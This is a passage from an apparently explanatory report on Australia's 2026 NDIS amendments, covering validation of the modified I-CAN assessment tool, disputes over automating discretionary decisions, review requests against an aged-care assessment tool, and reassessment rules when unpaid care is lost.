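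Part of the disagreement may be about what "validated" means. Researchers could show that two assessors usually give the same person similar ratings without showing that the ratings reflect that person's needs. Even if the ratings are accurate, the rules may not convert them into enough money. Evidence about the original I-CAN also may not apply to the modified version. The agency is right to use mock assessments to test whether the budgets are appropriate. It should report the results by type of disability, because the average budget could be adequate even if autistic people's budgets were too low.

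The legal limits on automation have also been disputed. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, examined a bill that, as introduced, would have let the agency's chief executive automate decisions involving discretion or judgement. They knew of no precedent for this in Australian law. They accepted that automation could improve the service, but wanted people to make discretionary decisions unless automating them clearly benefited the person affected.

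Brennan and colleagues also pointed to a tool that Australia introduced in 2024 to assess older people for care. Human assessors have to accept its results. By March 2026, people had made 834 requests for review, which shows that a result can still be disputed even when staff must accept it. Working out how often the tool was wrong would require the number of assessments and the results of the reviews.

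According to the Australian Department of Health's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), the House of Representatives amended the bill in July with the stated aim of strengthening safeguards for participants. The Senate made further changes, and Parliament passed it on 19 August. Ability News' *The end of the NDIS* reports that Senator David Pocock still considered the automation provisions unacceptable.

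Under the new law, people can also ask for a full reassessment before the scheduled date only if their support needs or circumstances have changed in a significant and lasting way, which can include losing unpaid help (NDIS, 2026). The agency then has 90 days to decide whether to reassess the plan. People can ask for urgent changes separately, but someone whose mother has died may still spend three months on a budget based largely on the unpaid help she used to provide.

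Participants cannot yet check how the new system would set their budgets, because the department plans to publish the details of the calculation only after more testing. With those details, an advocate could run her own paired test by entering the same person's information twice, once with a relative's unpaid help and once without, to see how much the budget changes.
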